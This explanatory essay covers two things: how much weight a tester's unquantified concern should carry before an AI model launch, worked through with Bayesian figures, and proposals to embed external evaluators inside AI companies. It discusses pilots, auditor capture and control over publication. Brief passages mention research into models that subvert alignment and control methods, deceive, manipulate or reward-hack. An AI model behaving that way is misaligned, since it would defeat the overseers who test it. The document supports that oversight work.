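Suppose an experienced tester reports, shortly before a launch, that the model seems wrong in a way she can't measure. How much this should count depends on her record. Take an illustrative set of 100 launches, of which 10 have a serious flaw. The tester flags 60% of flawed launches and 10% of sound ones. She therefore flags six of the 10 flawed launches and nine of the 90 sound ones, and 6 of her 15 flags are right. In general, if $b$ is the share of launches with a flaw, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flag is right is

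$$p = \frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 40\%$$

Her flag raises the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to 40%, so a manager has reason to take it seriously even though most of her flags will be wrong. When she raises no flag, the chance is 4 in 85, or about 5%.

Whether 40% justifies a delay depends on what is at stake. Let $D$ be the cost of the delay, $H$ the harm that the flaw would do after launch, and $q$ the chance that an investigation during the delay finds the flaw in time. On average, delaying is worthwhile if

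$$p \times q \times H > D, \quad \text{or} \quad H > \frac{D}{pq}$$

If an investigation has an even chance of success and a tester has flagged a concern, a delay is justified when the possible harm is more than five times the cost of waiting. Without a flag, the harm would have to be about 43 times the cost. For a delay that costs $2 million, the two thresholds are $10 million and $85 million. If the possible harm falls between them, the company should delay only if the tester has flagged a concern. If it is greater than $85 million, the company should investigate further even if she hasn't.

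The answer is sensitive to the assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Situation | Share of flags that are right | Harm must exceed the cost of delay by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 5 |
| Tester wrongly flags 30% of sound launches | 18% | 11 |
| Only 1 launch in 100 has a serious flaw | 6% | 35 |
| Two testers flag the same launch independently | 80% | 2.5 |

Judging by the last row, a second tester should examine the model before anyone delays a launch, without hearing what bothered the first one. This takes little effort, and if both testers object, the case for waiting is much stronger. The 80% figure applies only if they make mistakes independently, so it would be too high for two colleagues with the same training or a shared dislike of the model's tone.

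A team also can't let every flag stop a launch. If five independent testers each flag 10% of sound launches, 41% of sound launches will get at least one flag. An agreed procedure would help. Each flag would get a second reading within a day, then a short investigation with a named person in charge, and the launch would be delayed if the findings met a set threshold. Companies should set that threshold before testing begins, when nobody knows which launch it will affect. This procedure is untested, and most companies don't yet have the records to estimate a tester's hit rate or false-alarm rate. Until they do, they can at least stop dismissing a flag because of a good score on a benchmark that doesn't measure the flagged problem.

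### Putting evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested nearly finished models through the same kind of connection customers use. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing them inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

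Embedded evaluators could see failures that appear before a model is finished or outside the model itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluation organisation that hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. GovAI, which studies AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It recommends starting with how a company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. It also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

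Research on expertise also supports embedding evaluators in the company, because people need long contact with a system to learn what is normal for it and need to find out whether their suspicions were right. An embedded evaluator can ask an engineer what a new reward was for, then watch what happens when the company changes it. An outsider with three weeks' access to a nearly finished model can do neither. This benefit is inferred, since nobody has compared what embedded and external evaluators find in the same model.

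The first pilots are more limited than originally promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also finds that the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge, though he thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators and deserves credit for acting voluntarily.

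The pilots also concentrate on failures that already have names. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods people use to align and control them. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and whether anyone could detect such intentions in a model's reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. These are important questions, and a clear scope makes it easier to hold both sides to an agreement. But six weeks is a short time to learn what is normal at a company, and an evaluator who finds something outside the scope may have neither the time nor the permission to pursue it. Future agreements could reserve part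 of each evaluator's time, perhaps a day a week, to follow up anything unexpected, although this idea is untested.

The main worry about embedding evaluators in a company is that they will come to identify with it. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Money creates a similar pressure even without friendship. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind new state laws on AI evaluators, has heard some evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The laws set standards for verification organisations and create a public registry of evaluators.

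People who favour private verifiers over government inspectors reply that the verifiers understand the technology better and that competition keeps them good at their work. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out this case, but as its title suggests, if developers choose their verifiers, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. That would remove much of the financial pressure, but the body would have to decide who is qualified with the same lack of evidence that hampers the European rules.

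Control over publication also matters. Amodei would let Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. Some delay is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit. But when nobody understands an odd behaviour, keeping it secret could also stop an expert elsewhere from recognising it. Apollo has at least secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, so readers can tell what its staff were unable to examine.

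Rules on money and publication deal with evaluators who notice a problem but hesitate to report it. Capture can also stop evaluators from noticing a problem, because they adopt the staff's explanations and no longer find certain behaviour strange. Checks for conflicts of interest would not catch this, since these evaluators have nothing to hide. In the studies of nuclear plants and steel mills, the person who found the real problem had often just arrived, which suggests replacing some evaluators regularly. Replacing all of them at once would lose their knowledge of what is normal. One untested option is for a team of six to replace two members every four months, so that each person stays for a year and two are always recent arrivals. New arrivals should write down everything that seems strange in their first two weeks, before their colleagues explain it.
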